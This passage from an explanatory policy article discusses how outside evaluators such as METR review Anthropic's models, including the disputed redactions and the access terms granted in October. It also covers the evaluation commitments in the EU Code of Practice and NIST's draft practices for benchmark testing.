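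Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was worried about. This is a serious reason, but it also fits Anthropic's commercial interest, as McCandlish acknowledged. It is a clearer justification for keeping details from competitors than from a government or a second team of reviewers bound to secrecy. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress ask for the full report.

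Better terms of access for outside reviewers would also help. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they may publish without prior approval, subject to redactions in limited areas such as customer data and some details of model design. Reviewers with such access could also record forecasts before each new model finishes training. The public could then eventually see how often the forecasts had been right, even if the evidence stayed secret.

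### Official requirements

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to evaluate their models rigorously enough for others to reproduce the results, to elicit the models' abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could, and to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. They also agree, with some exceptions, to involve independent evaluators. These commitments address the premises about test coverage, elicitation and safety margins, but the Code doesn't specify how large a margin is enough.

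Guidance in the US is voluntary and narrower. In January 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology published draft practices for automated benchmark tests of language models. They cover choosing a benchmark that fits the evaluation's purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. An evaluator who followed them would avoid many of the errors audits have found in benchmarks, but would still have to decide what score should change a developer's plans.
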